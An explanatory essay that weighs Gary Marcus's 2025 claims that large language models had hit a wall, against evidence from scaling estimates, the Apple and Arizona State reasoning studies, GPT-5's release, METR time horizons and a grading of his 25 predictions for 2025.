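# Gary Marcus and the claim that 2025 vindicated skeptics of large language models

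## What did Marcus and other skeptics claim in 2025?

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist, an emeritus professor at New York University and probably the best-known critic of large language models (LLMs), the technology behind today's chatbots. His early research was on how children learn language. He later founded a machine-learning company, Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought in 2016, and since 2022 he has written a newsletter that had almost 85,000 subscribers by October 2025. Throughout 2025 he argued that events had vindicated him. He wrote that making LLMs bigger no longer improved them as much as it once had, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was not close.

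LLMs are neural networks that learn to predict text, and they are the basis of ChatGPT and Claude. AGI has no agreed definition. In the New York Times, Marcus (2025) described it as AI "as smart and as flexible as any human expert" in *The Fever Dream of Imminent ‘Superintelligence’ Is Finally Breaking*. He set a higher standard in his newsletter in June 2025, writing in *A knockout blow for LLMs?* that AGI should combine human adaptiveness with the reliability of an ordinary computer. A system that makes basic arithmetic errors would not qualify, even though people sometimes make them too. This demanding standard makes it easier to conclude that a system is not yet AGI.

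### Scaling laws and reasoning models

In pre-training, one stage of building an LLM, engineers feed a huge amount of text to a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. An automatic procedure adjusts the parameters so that the network predicts each next word slightly better. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how the prediction error depends on the number of parameters, the amount of text and the computing power used in training. They found that the error follows a power law in each, and these relationships are called scaling laws. For computing power C, the error falls roughly as C^(−a), where a is a small constant, so every tenfold increase in C reduces the error by about the same percentage.

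A power law of this kind has diminishing returns, because each further step down in error takes ten times the resources of the one before. The scaling laws also describe only prediction error, so they don't establish how much more useful an assistant becomes when its error falls by a few percent.

Pure scaling is the strategy of following these curves with more text, more parameters and more computing power, but no new kind of component. In late 2024 the labs began to add a form of reinforcement learning. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival company, described the procedure to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Ilya Sutskever*. Engineers give the model a problem, the model produces thousands of intermediate steps and then a solution, and a grader's score for the solution is used as a training signal for every step. The result is a reasoning model, an LLM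 that writes out its working before it answers. Early examples were o1, from OpenAI, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Whoever runs such a model can also get better answers by letting it work longer, which is called inference scaling. Marcus usually calls it test-time compute.

### The argument from distribution shift

Marcus's case against LLMs predates them. In 1998 he trained small neural networks on about the simplest task there is, outputting the same number they were given, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks correctly reproduced some even numbers that were not in the training data, but they failed systematically on odd numbers. (Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so the training never required a 1 in the last place.) In *'Not on the Best Path'*, an interview with Leah Hoffmann in Communications of the ACM, Marcus concluded that neural networks interpolate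 well between cases like those in their training data but extrapolate badly beyond them. Researchers call the difference between the training cases and the later ones distribution shift. In 1999 he added an experiment with seven-month-old infants, who could extrapolate in a way that the standard networks of the time could not.

Marcus applied the argument to LLMs in the essay that made him notorious, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, which Nautilus published in March 2022, before ChatGPT existed. One of his examples was a Tesla that recognized neither a person in the middle of the road nor the stop sign they were holding up, so the human driver had to take over. More data would help with the next such person, but Marcus thought it would not help with the next unusual situation, because the network had learned resemblances rather than a rule.

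Marcus made three arguments against the scaling laws. First, they measure how well a model predicts words, which is not "genuine comprehension". Second, they are observations, unlike the law of gravity, and might stop holding, as Moore's law for computer chips arguably had. Third, the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". To support this, he cited research from DeepMind and elsewhere in which models larger than GPT-3 improved less on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and a Google paper in which bigger models became more fluent but no more trustworthy.

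He proposed bringing back symbols as the remedy. A rule over variables applies even to cases that don't resemble earlier examples. Anyone who knows that x = y + 2 can work out x for any y, and a word processor's copy command works on every document, including those not yet written. Neurosymbolic AI combines such rules, in the form of logic or program code, with neural networks that learn from data. As evidence that the older symbolic approach was still viable, the Nautilus essay cited a 2021 contest in NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon every time, where a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entry by three to one.

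By 2025 Marcus had added two requirements for AI systems. In the Times essay, he wrote that they need an explicit world model, meaning a record of the people and things in a situation that the system keeps up to date, much as a reader keeps track of a novel's characters and what they want. He argued that LLMs make illegal chess moves, no matter how many games they have trained on, because they lack such a model. He also wanted developers to build in basic concepts such as time, space and causality, because infants seem to start life with some grasp of them.

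The first step of the argument does not establish the rest. A 1998 result about a tiny network shows what that network could not do. It is an empirical question whether a model with billions of parameters, trained on a large share of the public internet, has the same weakness to a degree that matters. An LLM may be very useful if nearly everything people ask of it is close to something in its training. Marcus himself also noticed a way around the weakness. LLMs can write Python programs to supplement "their own weaknesses with outside symbolic code", as he put it in June 2025, though he added that even this was unreliable. If it became reliable, the systems would have acquired rules without the redesign he was asking for, though he might prefer to say that they had become neurosymbolic.

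In his November 2024 post *CONFIRMED*, Marcus named the computer scientists Melanie Mitchell, Subbarao Kambhampati and Ernest Davis and the linguist Emily Bender as people who had long stressed inherent limits in LLMs. They do not all make the same argument. Bender, with Timnit Gebru and others, described the models as "stochastic parrots" that repeat much but understand little. Kambhampati, who works on planning, argues that the steps reasoning models write out do not always correspond to how they reach the answer.

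### Four meanings of "hitting a wall"

The title of the 2022 essay became a slogan, and people who repeated it or mocked it in 2025 often had different propositions in mind. At least four are worth keeping apart:

- **(a)** Pure scaling will not produce AGI.
- **(b)** The returns to scaling are diminishing.
- **(c)** AI progress as a whole is stalling.
- **(d)** AGI is not imminent.

Claim (a) is only about pure scaling, and it had real opponents. Marcus (2025) recalled in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, a Fortune article, that Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, had written in 2022, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" But the claim is hard to refute, since only a lab that reached AGI by pure scaling could do so, and by 2025 the leading labs had added reinforcement learning. Claim (b) depends on what counts as a return. The scaling laws themselves imply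 it if returns are measured by prediction error per dollar. Skeptics usually made the stronger claim that each new generation of models improved less in ways that users would notice.

None of this implies (c), because progress in pre-training could slow drastically while reasoning models, tools or a new architecture kept AI as a whole advancing quickly. Nor does (a) imply (d), because AGI might arrive soon by another route. Claim (d) also can't be tested unless it includes a date.

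In the 2022 essay, Marcus made claim (a) in substance and hedged claim (b) with "perhaps" and "may". He wrote that human-like AI was "a long way" off but didn't give a year. Only the title suggests claim (c), and it is broader than the position he later defended because it names deep learning in general. In the June 2025 post, he insisted that deep learning was not dead and that LLMs were just one form of it.

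### A year of vindications

The declarations began shortly before 2025. Marcus stated (b) plainly in the *CONFIRMED* post, announcing that LLMs had "reached a point of diminishing returns". He cited the investor Marc Andreessen and a report that gains from OpenAI's next model were slowing.

Then DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched o1 and intensified a price war. Early in 2025, in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, Marcus wrote that the DeepSeek era had vindicated his 2022 essay. He now gave its key claim as being that more data and compute in existing LLM designs "would not bring us to AGI". He noted that prominent people such as Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had come to agree that scaling laws were not physical laws, and that hallucinations (confident false statements) persisted in the newest products. He also saw the success of reasoning models as support for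 his view, because it showed that the field had needed new techniques.

That last move is fair as far as (a) goes, but someone who treats progress by new methods as confirmation cannot also treat the field as stuck. He also counted R1 as neurosymbolic AI because DeepSeek had trained it with a "rule-based reward system". This stretches the term, because the rules check answers during training and the resulting model is still a neural network. AlphaGo, the Go program that the Nautilus essay gave as an example of a hybrid, searches through a tree of possible moves while it plays. If a rule anywhere in the training process were enough, almost every AI system would qualify. The same post includes some of his frankest concessions: that there had been one more huge advance since 2022, that he had written the essay "too soon", and that he had not foreseen how well a tool like OpenAI's Deep Research,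 which compiles reports from the web, might work.

The Fortune article followed on 19 February. According to its headline, pure scaling "has failed to produce AGI". This is weaker than (a), since a method that has not worked yet may work later. In the article, Marcus wrote that scaling was "no longer bringing the massive returns it once did", which is (b), and that AGI seemed "(at least in the near term) increasingly unlikely", which is (d). He also wrote that the AI companies were "making mild improvements but not solving the core problems". This comes close to (c), and it covers everything that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek were doing, including reasoning models, not only pure scaling.

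Marcus used stronger language in April, after a disappointing release from Meta. "Scaling has run out (like I said it would)", wrote Marcus (2025), in *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can’t reason*, adding that all of his 25 predictions for 2025 were on track. This was a stronger claim than diminishing returns, and his 2022 essay had not forecast it. Over the summer he took a paper by Apple researchers as proof that reasoning models had not solved the problem of distribution shift. Marcus (2025), in *GPT-5*, then called OpenAI's long-awaited model "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming".

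Marcus's New York Times essay of 3 September is the most careful statement of the year. He wrote that GPT-5 showed that "scaling has lost steam" and that the chances of AGI by 2027 "now seem remote". These are claim (b) and a version of claim (d) that events can test. He also called GPT-5 "a step forward", which is hard to reconcile with (c).

In late September, Marcus used the headline "Game over for pure LLMs". By October he had dropped the word "pure", and the headline was *Game over. AGI is not imminent* (2025). His evidence included the Apple paper, a follow-up from Arizona State University, GPT-5, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's estimate that AGI was a decade away. Marcus concluded that anyone who expected "the current paradigm to be close to AGI" was delusional. In October 2025, the current paradigm meant LLMs with reinforcement learning, long reasoning and tools. Marcus had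 therefore widened his claim from pure LLMs, which the labs had already modified, to everything the labs were doing, and he reused much of the evidence for the narrower claim without comment. He made his last declaration of the year, "I said it would never work. It didn't", in *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead*, after NeurIPS, the field's largest conference.

Marcus did not assert (c) outright in any of these pieces. In November, he still granted in *A trillion dollars is a terrible thing to waste* that each larger model brought "measurable improvements". But a reader who saw only "hitting a wall", "scaling is over" and "game over" might understandably think he believed AI had stopped getting better. Others came closer to asserting (c). In August, the computer scientist Cal Newport raised it as a question in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*

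### Sutton and Sutskever

Two of the people Marcus cited in the autumn carried special weight because both were known as advocates of scale. Richard Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning. His 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power have always beaten methods that build in human knowledge, and advocates of bigger LLMs quoted it constantly. Sutton criticized LLMs on a podcast in September 2025. Marcus reacted within minutes to a summary of the interview, writing in *Game over for pure LLMs* that one could "search and replace Sutton's name with mine".

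Sutton told Dwarkesh Patel in *Richard Sutton* that LLMs learn from the wrong thing. He said they learn what a person would say in a given situation, whereas an animal learns what happens when it acts, and keeps learning all its life. An LLM in use, he argued, has no goal in the outside world, no feedback on whether its last statement was right, and no way to change itself when something unexpected happens. Patel objected that reinforcement learning had already given models the goal of solving mathematics problems, and that they had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is a matter of computing consequences, while the empirical world "has to be learned".

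Sutton does sound like Marcus on generalization. He said deep learning is "really bad" at it, and that when a model generalizes well, it is because researchers tinkered until it did. But when asked what had surprised him in his career, he said that general methods such as search and learning had "just totally won" their old contest with "human-enabled systems like symbolic methods". This rejects half of Marcus's program. Sutton distrusts LLMs because they contain so much human knowledge, and he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, whereas Marcus thinks LLMs have too little built in. Marcus acknowledged in the same post that they agreed about the problems and "less so about the solutions". Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning. The company aims to build a mind with a trillion parameters, and Sutton puts LLMs at roughly a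 quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

Sutskever's interview came out in November. He divided recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and told Patel that the field was now back in an age of research, "just with big computers". Pre-training data are finite, and he did not believe that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. He thought the deepest problem was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but isn't likely to have a better career than a talented classmate who practiced for 100. He expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out". He has an interest in this conclusion, since his company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3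 billion on the promise of a different technical approach.

All of this supports (a), and most of it supports (b). Marcus also presented Sutskever as open to neurosymbolic techniques and innate knowledge, but the interview offers much less support for that. Sutskever granted that evolution may have equipped people to see and move, and perhaps given them emotions that guide their decisions. But he pointed out that people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and that evolution cannot have prepared them for either. He inferred that humans have some better general learning principle, "probably not so much a complicated prior". When Patel suggested that one particular improvement might be hard for a network to learn, Sutskever called this a lack of faith and said there was "nothing deep learning can't do".

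Sutskever's forecast for a system that learns as well as a person was five to 20 years, which rules out 2027 but not 2030. Two days after the interview made headlines as the end of scaling, he clarified on X that scaling would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, although something important would still be missing. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reported the post as a retreat. The most celebrated of Marcus's converts therefore explicitly disagreed with him on (c).

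## Did GPT-5 and the reasoning studies show a wall?

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, almost two and a half years after GPT-4. Many people had come to treat it as a test of whether LLMs were still improving. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had raised expectations before the launch by posting a picture of the Death Star from a Star Wars film. At the launch, he said that using GPT-5 was like talking to "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything".

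Two days later, Marcus published a review listing errors that users had found within hours, including a faulty demonstration of the Bernoulli effect, illegal chess moves and mistakes in basic reading. About 3,000 people successfully petitioned OpenAI to bring back an older model. On the prediction market Polymarket, OpenAI's chance of having the best model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% in an hour. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, GPT-5 scored lower than Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI had released a month earlier.

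Some of this is evidence about OpenAI but little evidence about LLMs in general. Polymarket bettors were comparing OpenAI with rivals that were also building LLMs. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed that OpenAI had botched the release, but thought the models were obviously good and that many of the complaints concerned GPT-5's personality. In *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* (2025), he complained that Washington was nonetheless deciding that AI wouldn't improve much more.

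Marcus granted that GPT-5 was "not a terrible model". He had tried it for about an hour, and it got several of his first questions right and failed only on images. But he judged it "barely better" than Grok 4 and concluded that "pure scaling simply isn't the path to AGI", which is claim (a). He also explained what he meant by hitting a wall: "Real progress on some dimensions, but stuck in place on others." That modest definition would fit most technologies that are improving quickly. He blamed distribution shift for the lack of progress on some dimensions, and he cited two studies as evidence that reasoning models had not overcome it.

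### Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the first of the studies, came from Apple in June. It used four puzzles because their difficulty can be adjusted without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks this takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, so seven disks need 127 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

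They tested OpenAI's o3-mini at two settings, DeepSeek's R1, a smaller model derived from R1, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times, and a simulator checked every move. Models without reasoning training did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, while the reasoning models did better on harder ones. Beyond some size, both kinds scored close to zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. R1 solved 18% of the eight-disk puzzles and almost none with nine.

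The Apple team was surprised that, as the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the models wrote less reasoning even though they were well under their length limit. It was also surprised that giving the models the algorithm in the prompt, so that they only had to carry it out, did not help. Marcus called the paper "pretty devastating to LLMs".

The most widely shared reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which Alex Lawsen wrote largely with Anthropic's Claude Opus. The software engineer Tim Kellogg quoted Lawsen's admission that he had intended the paper "as obvious satire" in *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral* (2025), and Marcus dismissed it as "an error-ridden joke" in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. But some of its points were real, and other researchers checked them.

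One objection concerned River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of actors and agents must cross a river without leaving any actor among rival agents. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet Apple had scored models as failing it. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those sizes in a revised version, but replied that their finding survived because the models mostly collapsed at three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 moves. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, then tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on solvable versions. With a boat for three, it had little trouble with three pairs but struggled with four or five. With a boat for four, it reliably moved 100 pairs across. The collapse at three pairs therefore did not hold for reasoning models in general.

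The critics' other main objection concerned the length of the answers. Lawsen assumed about ten tokens (words or pieces of words) per move and calculated that a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks. By his own figures, the limit can't explain failures at eight disks, an objection Marcus also made in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*. Lawsen's alternative explanation was that the models choose to stop early. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, found some support for this when he reran the puzzle for *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025). From nine disks up, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would write that the task was too long to do by hand, give the correct algorithm, and then list wrong moves without working through it.

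The Spanish replication is the best test of whether output limits explain the failures. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time to keep each answer short, but it still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse and often moved disks back and forth in an endless loop. Marcus was therefore right that output limits are not the whole explanation.

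Small errors could produce a sharp collapse, because one wrong move spoils a whole solution. A model that gets 99.9% of tokens right, at ten tokens per move, has about a 73% chance of completing the five-disk puzzle but only an 8% chance with eight disks. Shojaee and colleagues answered a version of this objection by removing the randomness from R1's choice of tokens, and R1 still collapsed. That test rules out only one source of error, since a model without randomness can still make mistakes. However, a constant error rate doesn't fit all the data, because Claude got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve.

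Finally, the models could solve the puzzle by writing code. Lawsen asked several of them for a program that solves it with 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy, though from few trials. Marcus called this "a huge win for neurosymbolic AI", since code is symbolic. The Apple team replied that they wanted to measure reasoning, and that a student who uses software in a calculus exam has not shown that they understand calculus. Chan asked why anyone should judge the prospects of AGI from the LLM alone, when even ordinary chatbots come with a code interpreter.

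I think much of this last exchange turns on which claim is at issue.

 

If code makes up for the weakness, pure scaling may still be a dead end, as claim (a) holds, but the weakness is no longer much of a reason to believe claim (d), that AGI is far away. Chan also said that a stronger critique should explain why the limitation matters for the abilities that make people optimistic, such as writing software, and why researchers won't overcome it. The Apple paper shows that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long procedure without using code, but it doesn't explain either of these things.

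### The Arizona State "mirage"

Marcus gave even more weight to the second study, which he said "fully vindicates" what he had argued for nearly 30 years. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) examines chain-of-thought reasoning, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. Nobody outside the labs knows exactly what data commercial models were trained on, so the Arizona State team trained their own models from scratch on an artificial task. One operation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. Another moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. Each problem consists of a short string and two operations to apply in order.

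The models were right 100% of the time on combinations they had seen in training. When the team trained them on three of the four possible combinations and tested them on the fourth, accuracy fell to 0.01%. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters. This is close to what Marcus found in 1998. It is a real failure, because the models had seen both operations and only had to combine them in a new way.

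Some of the other results are less informative. Accuracy was 0% when the test included an operation that had never appeared in training, but the problem identified the operation only by a label, and no person could have worked out what the label meant either. The paper also includes a theorem that a model's expected error on new data is at most the sum of its training error, a term proportional to the difference between the distributions of the training data and the new data, and a term that shrinks as the training set grows. Because this is only an upper limit, it allows performance to get worse as the distributions move apart but doesn't show that it must.

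Marcus was wrong to write that the team had shown the same weakness "even in the latest, greatest models". The models the team trained from scratch had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters. A revised version of the paper, released after Marcus's post, adds two existing models that were given further training on the artificial task. On the new combination, Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, scored 8.5%, and Qwen3, with 14 billion, scored 0.01%. Neither was among the leading models of August 2025, and intensive training on one narrow format may itself have made them rigid.

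Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their task may not capture the richness of natural language, and that they can't measure how far a question lies from a commercial model's training data. They also found that the models quickly learned an unfamiliar combination when it made up about 0.015% of the data in further training. They call this a patch that leaves the lack of abstract reasoning in place. That may be right, but if so few examples are enough, a model trained on much of the internet may rarely face a kind of problem that was missing from its training data.

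### Was GPT-5 scaled up?

Marcus also based his argument on GPT-5 itself, writing in the New York Times that it showed "decisively" that scaling had lost steam. Mowshowitz and Shakeel Hashim, the editor of the AI publication Transformer, both objected that the essay never mentioned that GPT-5 was not a scaled-up model. Marcus called Hashim's reply intellectually dishonest. He said that he had compared GPT-5 with GPT-4, and that GPT-5 was surely larger. He added that if OpenAI had chosen not to scale, that was even more reason to think scaling had reached diminishing returns.

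OpenAI does not publish how much compute it uses to train its models, but the research group Epoch AI estimates it. GPT-4 took about a hundred times as much training compute as GPT-3, and GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, took about ten times as much as GPT-4, according to *Notes and updates on GPT-5* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. But GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to OpenAI's decision to scale up post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, on a smaller model. If the earlier trend had continued, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations for pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025).

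These estimates are consistent with Marcus's claim that GPT-5 used more compute than GPT-4. But the increase was less than tenfold, compared with about a hundredfold between earlier generations. GPT-5 therefore isn't evidence of what happens when a lab scales up by the usual amount.

GPT-4.5 is a better test, and it partly supports both sides. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow used eight Llama 3 models of different sizes to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 did as well as this trend predicted, or slightly better, so scaling was still working. But the model was a commercial disappointment. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models, and that this was "a big disaster" from OpenAI's perspective.

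Marcus's second answer is therefore the better one. OpenAI's choice is evidence that, in 2025, another dollar spent on pre-training produced less improvement than another dollar spent on reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz conceded this when he wrote that increasing model size alone had fallen behind other methods because of its cost. But a company may postpone an investment that is still worthwhile because a newer one offers a better return. Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6, which would make little sense if scaling had stopped working.

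### How large was the gain?

Marcus judged GPT-5 to be merely incremental, but he supported this with an uneven comparison. He compared GPT-4 with GPT-3 and GPT-3 with GPT-2, but GPT-5 with Grok 4, a competitor's month-old model. GPT-5 was indeed unimpressive against its immediate rivals. The forecaster Peter Wildeford (2025) found in *GPT-5: a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people* that it was about level with Grok and Gemini on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions, and that its lead on advanced mathematics was only about as large as the existing trend predicted.

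Progress looks larger over a longer period. On the hardest part of GPQA, where guessing would score 25%, Epoch AI lists 35% for Anthropic's Claude 2 in July 2023, 49% for OpenAI's GPT-4o in August 2024 and 87% for Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch AI also compared the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and found dramatic improvements both times on the benchmarks people cared about at the time. It described its method as naive, and no single objective scale exists for such comparisons.

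Epoch attributes the disappointment with GPT-5 to the pace of releases. OpenAI released few major updates between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so users saw most of the improvement at once. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, they had GPT-4o, o1, o3 and strong models from other companies. Someone who moved from o3 to GPT-5 saw only the last small part of the gain since GPT-4.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress without relying on version numbers. Its staff time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and have models attempt the same tasks. They then fit a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time a person needs. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which that chance is 50%. METR estimated GPT-4's horizon at about five minutes and GPT-5's at about two hours and 17 minutes. Historically, the horizon of the best models doubled about every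 210 days, which is a little more than threefold growth in a year. In 2025 it doubled about every 135 days, a rate that would multiply it by about six and a half in a year.

These figures come from self-contained tasks with clear success criteria, so they don't describe ordinary jobs. A model with a two-hour horizon also fails half of the tasks of that length. Marcus, who wants AGI to be as reliable as a calculator, can fairly say that a 50% success rate is a low standard. But the rate of improvement is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI was stalling.

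### Failures found by searching

Much of the case against GPT-5 consisted of individual mistakes. In his Times essay, Marcus wrote that GPT-5 failed simple math questions, couldn't count reliably and gave absurd answers to old riddles. The mathematician Daniel Litt agreed that people can get the best models to make such errors, but thought Marcus's description would mislead readers about the models' mathematical abilities. Mowshowitz added that the riddles were usually famous ones altered to trick a model into giving the familiar answer.

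A failure that someone found by searching shows that the model can fail, but not how often. Suppose a model answers 99.9% of questions correctly, and a thousand users each ask it ten. They will find about ten mistakes, which is enough for a damning thread. If the model were right only 90% of the time, they would find about a thousand, but the thread might look much the same. A few examples therefore can't support the claim that the model "couldn't count reliably", which is about how often it fails.

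A single failure is enough to refute Altman's description of GPT-5 as an expert "in anything", and it matters wherever an attacker can choose the question or nobody checks the answer. Altered riddles can also be good evidence for Marcus's theory if the tester includes a comparison. Chan noticed that models did much better at River Crossing with three pairs when he used a familiar name for it, "missionaries and cannibals" or "jealous husbands". The logic was the same, so the difference suggests that the models were partly relying on memory.

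In a note on *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) saw Apple's puzzles as a more thorough version of such trick questions. They are more informative than most because the Apple team varied the size of each puzzle and reported how often the models failed. Marcus pointed out that when a newer model passes an old test, outsiders can't tell whether it has improved in general or its developers have trained it on that problem. GPT-5, for instance, could count the r's in "blueberries" by the time he tried it.

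### What the evidence supports

Claim (b), that the returns to scaling are diminishing, has the best support, at least for pre-training and in terms of value for money. That support comes mostly from GPT-4.5 and OpenAI's decision to use its compute elsewhere, and much less from the quality of GPT-5. Claim (a), that pure scaling will not produce AGI, is plausible, and the two papers describe a weakness that might explain why. But neither paper tested whether the weakness shrinks in much larger models, and GPT-5 was not a case of pure scaling.

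The evidence contradicts claim (c), that AI progress as a whole is stalling. Benchmark scores rose quickly in the year before GPT-5, and METR's time horizon was doubling faster than before. On claim (d), that AGI is not imminent, GPT-5 showed only that AGI had not arrived by August 2025. This contradicts predictions of AGI by that summer but is much weaker evidence about 2027 or 2030, since the labs had already begun to rely on reinforcement learning and tools.

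## How did Marcus's predictions for 2025 turn out?

Around New Year, Marcus published 25 predictions for 2025, the first of which was that AGI would not arrive that year. He contrasted the list with Elon Musk's guess, from April 2024, that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". Marcus had high confidence in 17 of his predictions, medium confidence in six and low in two. At the end of 2025, he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions as correct. He didn't say which one had failed, and he gave no score for the other eight.

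Other people's evidence supports most of this. Jessica Taylor, who grades AI forecasts every year, agreed in *2025 in AI predictions* that no system had solved more than four of the ten Marcus-Brundage tasks, which come from a bet between Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* reported that agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, had disappointed in work other than programming. In one of his examples, ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu.

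Marcus also doubted that any company would have a technical moat, meaning a lead that rivals can't quickly copy. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) put the gap between the top American companies at no more than two months. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), four companies were within 25 points of each other in March 2026 on Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. A 25-point gap means users would choose the higher-ranked model only about 54% of the time.

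| Prediction | Confidence | Outcome at the end of 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI | High | Correct | Taylor |
| No single system solves more than four Marcus-Brundage tasks | High | Correct; perhaps one solved | Taylor |
| Hallucinations persist | High | Correct | Marcus |
| Agents far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow uses | High | Largely correct, but programming was a big exception | Newport |
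| Profits from AI models modest or nonexistent | High | Correct | Marcus |
| AI replaces less than 10% of the workforce | High | Correct | Newport |
| No technical moat; models converge, and some in Europe catch up | Medium | Correct about convergence, wrong about Europe | AI Futures Project; Stanford HAI |
| Valuations of major AI companies could start to fall | Medium | Wrong; OpenAI's rose from $300 billion to $500 billion | AI Futures Project |
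| Neurosymbolic AI becomes much more prominent | Medium | Disputed; depends on the definition | Marcus |
| A large cyberattack in which generative AI plays an important role | Low | Unclear; depends on what counts as large | Taylor |
| No "GPT-5 level" leap | Low | Largely correct by his definition | Marcus |

The last three rows are hard to score. Marcus wrote at the end of the year only that neurosymbolic AI was "starting to rise", which is weaker than his prediction. On cyberattacks, Brundage had expected an incident in 2025 that cost billions of dollars or killed hundreds of people, and Taylor saw no strong sign of one. But Anthropic reported in November that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organizations, which some people would call a large attack. Marcus had defined a "GPT-5 level" model as a huge leap "as judged by community consensus",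 so the disappointment with GPT-5 makes his prediction a hit, even though the model was far better than GPT-4.

### How much do the hits prove?

Marcus had also claimed seven out of seven for his 2024 predictions. He asked Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, to critique them. Habryka inverted each prediction and asked whether the original or its opposite fitted the facts better. For example, Marcus had predicted that lasting corporate adoption would be modest. The opposite was that adoption would be either close to zero or among the fastest of any technology in American history, and Habryka thought it was obviously among the fastest. He also counted more than 20 models at GPT-4's level where Marcus had predicted seven to ten, and he considered reasoning models the massive advance that Marcus had said would not come. Habryka gave him 3.25 out of seven, though he allowed that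 four wouldn't be a crazy score.

Marcus called this uncharitable. He replied that a company that tries AI has not necessarily adopted it, and that he had taken a risk by predicting that GPT-5 would not appear in 2024. The second point is a good one, because in January 2024 a prediction market gave a 76% chance that GPT-5 would come out before 2025, and it did not.

Habryka's test filters out predictions that are false or too vague to judge, but not true ones that nobody disputed. Marcus predicted with high confidence that copyright lawsuits over generative AI would continue throughout 2025. This fits the facts much better than its opposite, but hardly anyone expected the lawsuits to stop. Nine of his 17 high-confidence predictions were that something would continue, and such predictions are likely to be right. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple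 rule that nothing would change, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

Some of the thresholds were also generous to Marcus. One reader of his list pointed out that replacing even 5% of workers with AI in a single year would have a massive effect, yet Marcus could still have counted his prediction as correct. Another reader, commenting on Marcus's site, rewrote the list as an AI optimist might have written it, changing "No AGI in 2025" to "AGI could arrive as soon as 2026!"

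A correct prediction is stronger evidence of a forecaster's skill when rival forecasters thought the outcome less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that Marcus gave "no AGI in 2025" a probability of 99%, and that a forecaster who expects AGI in 2028 gave it 98%. Someone who began the year thinking the two equally likely to be the better forecaster should end it giving Marcus a probability of 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.98), or about 50.3%, which is almost no change. Musk said "probably", so suppose he gave "no AGI" only 30%. The same calculation for Marcus against Musk gives 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.30), or about 77%.

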